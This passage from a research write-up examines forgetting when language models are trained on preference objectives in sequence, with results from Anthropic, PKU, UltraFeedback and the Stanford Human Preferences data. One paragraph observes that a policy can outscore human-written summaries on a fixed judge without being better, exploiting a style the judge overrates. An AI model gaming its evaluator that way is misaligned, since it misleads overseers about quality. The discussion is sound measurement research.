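| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% | +1.7 |

The model's accuracy on the second objective before training on it helps explain the pattern. After training only on helpfulness in the Anthropic data, the model scored 41.1% on harmlessness, below the 50% baseline, so the next stage had to reverse some of its judgements. After training only on instruction following in UltraFeedback, it already scored 84.3% on honesty, so the next stage mostly reinforced its existing judgements. The PKU result shows that this explanation is incomplete, because training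 on helpfulness there raised accuracy on harmlessness to 73.5%, yet training on harmlessness still lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 9.9 points.

An average margin can also mislead. In that PKU run, the average helpfulness margin almost doubled, from 0.62 to 1.23, while accuracy fell. The margins for some pairs must have grown a great deal while those for many others became negative.

When helpfulness came before harmlessness in the Anthropic data, margins fell most on the pairs where the policy had been most confident. Some decline would be expected anyway, because the highest margins tend to be partly due to chance. But this can't explain the whole decline, since the most confident pairs in UltraFeedback gained most. If reward models behave similarly, EWC could be a poor choice for conflicting objectives, since it gives confident judgements the least protection.

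Bhandari and colleagues also compared the gradients of the two objectives during the second stage. The gradients were almost perpendicular in all eight runs, with average angles between 88.4 and 90.4 degrees. The researchers conclude that direct opposition between the objectives probably wasn't the main cause of the forgetting, though they checked only five to eight points in each run. If they are right, A-GEM would have helped little, because it removes only the part of an update that opposes the old gradient. The size of the weight change didn't predict forgetting either. Weights changed by about 16% in the UltraFeedback runs, which showed no forgetting, and by about 5% in the HelpSteer2 runs, which lost 6 to 9 points.

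### Abrupt switches and gradual narrowing

These benchmarks mostly switch abruptly from one subject or goal to another, whereas iterated RLHF can keep the same prompts and standards while the responses improve. It isn't obvious which causes more forgetting, since small changes can accumulate and similar rounds rely on more of the same weights.

A second test in the 2025 COPR paper is a little closer to RLHF. It uses the Stanford Human Preferences data, which cover 18 subjects such as baking and physics, split into three groups that are learned in sequence. COPR's backward transfer was −0.001, compared with −0.019 on the three different tasks, and CPPO's was −0.013, compared with −0.031. RRHF's was worse than on the three tasks, at −0.037 compared with −0.011. The results varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between runs, so the test doesn't establish that staying within one kind of task reduces forgetting.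 The groups were also chosen to make performance drop as much as possible from one to the next.

An earlier experiment on the same data tested whether old judgements carry over to new subjects. Zhang and colleagues added a scoring layer to the COPR policy, trained it on the first six subjects, and used it instead of people to rank responses for the next six. The final policy scored 0.902, compared with 0.897 when human labels were used throughout. Judgements about some subjects therefore transferred well to others, at least as measured by the fixed judge.

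That judge is another limitation. In *CPPO*, its average score was 3.21 for the best method's summaries and 2.90 for human-written ones. When human raters compared summaries of 100 posts, they rated the human-written ones highest, at 4.90 against 4.73 for CPPO's. The policy they rated was a larger model and the gap could be chance, but a policy can clearly outscore people on a fixed judge without writing better summaries. If a judge overrates a style, a policy that drifts towards that style will appear to have forgotten nothing.

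The UltraFeedback results are not necessarily the best guide to iterated RLHF, even though people's standards usually stay compatible from round to round. As in the example of the long-winded chatbot, consistent standards can still produce conflicting lessons about length. None of these benchmarks includes that reversal or the gradual disappearance of an old fault from the comparisons.

Anthropic's helpfulness data could be a more suitable test because the data already come in three phases, with better responses in each. Researchers could take 20,000 training comparisons from each phase, hold out others for testing, and train three reward models: one by warm start, one on the latest phase alone, and one on all phases so far. Testing each model after every phase on held-out comparisons from all three phases would show both staleness and forgetting as the policy improved.
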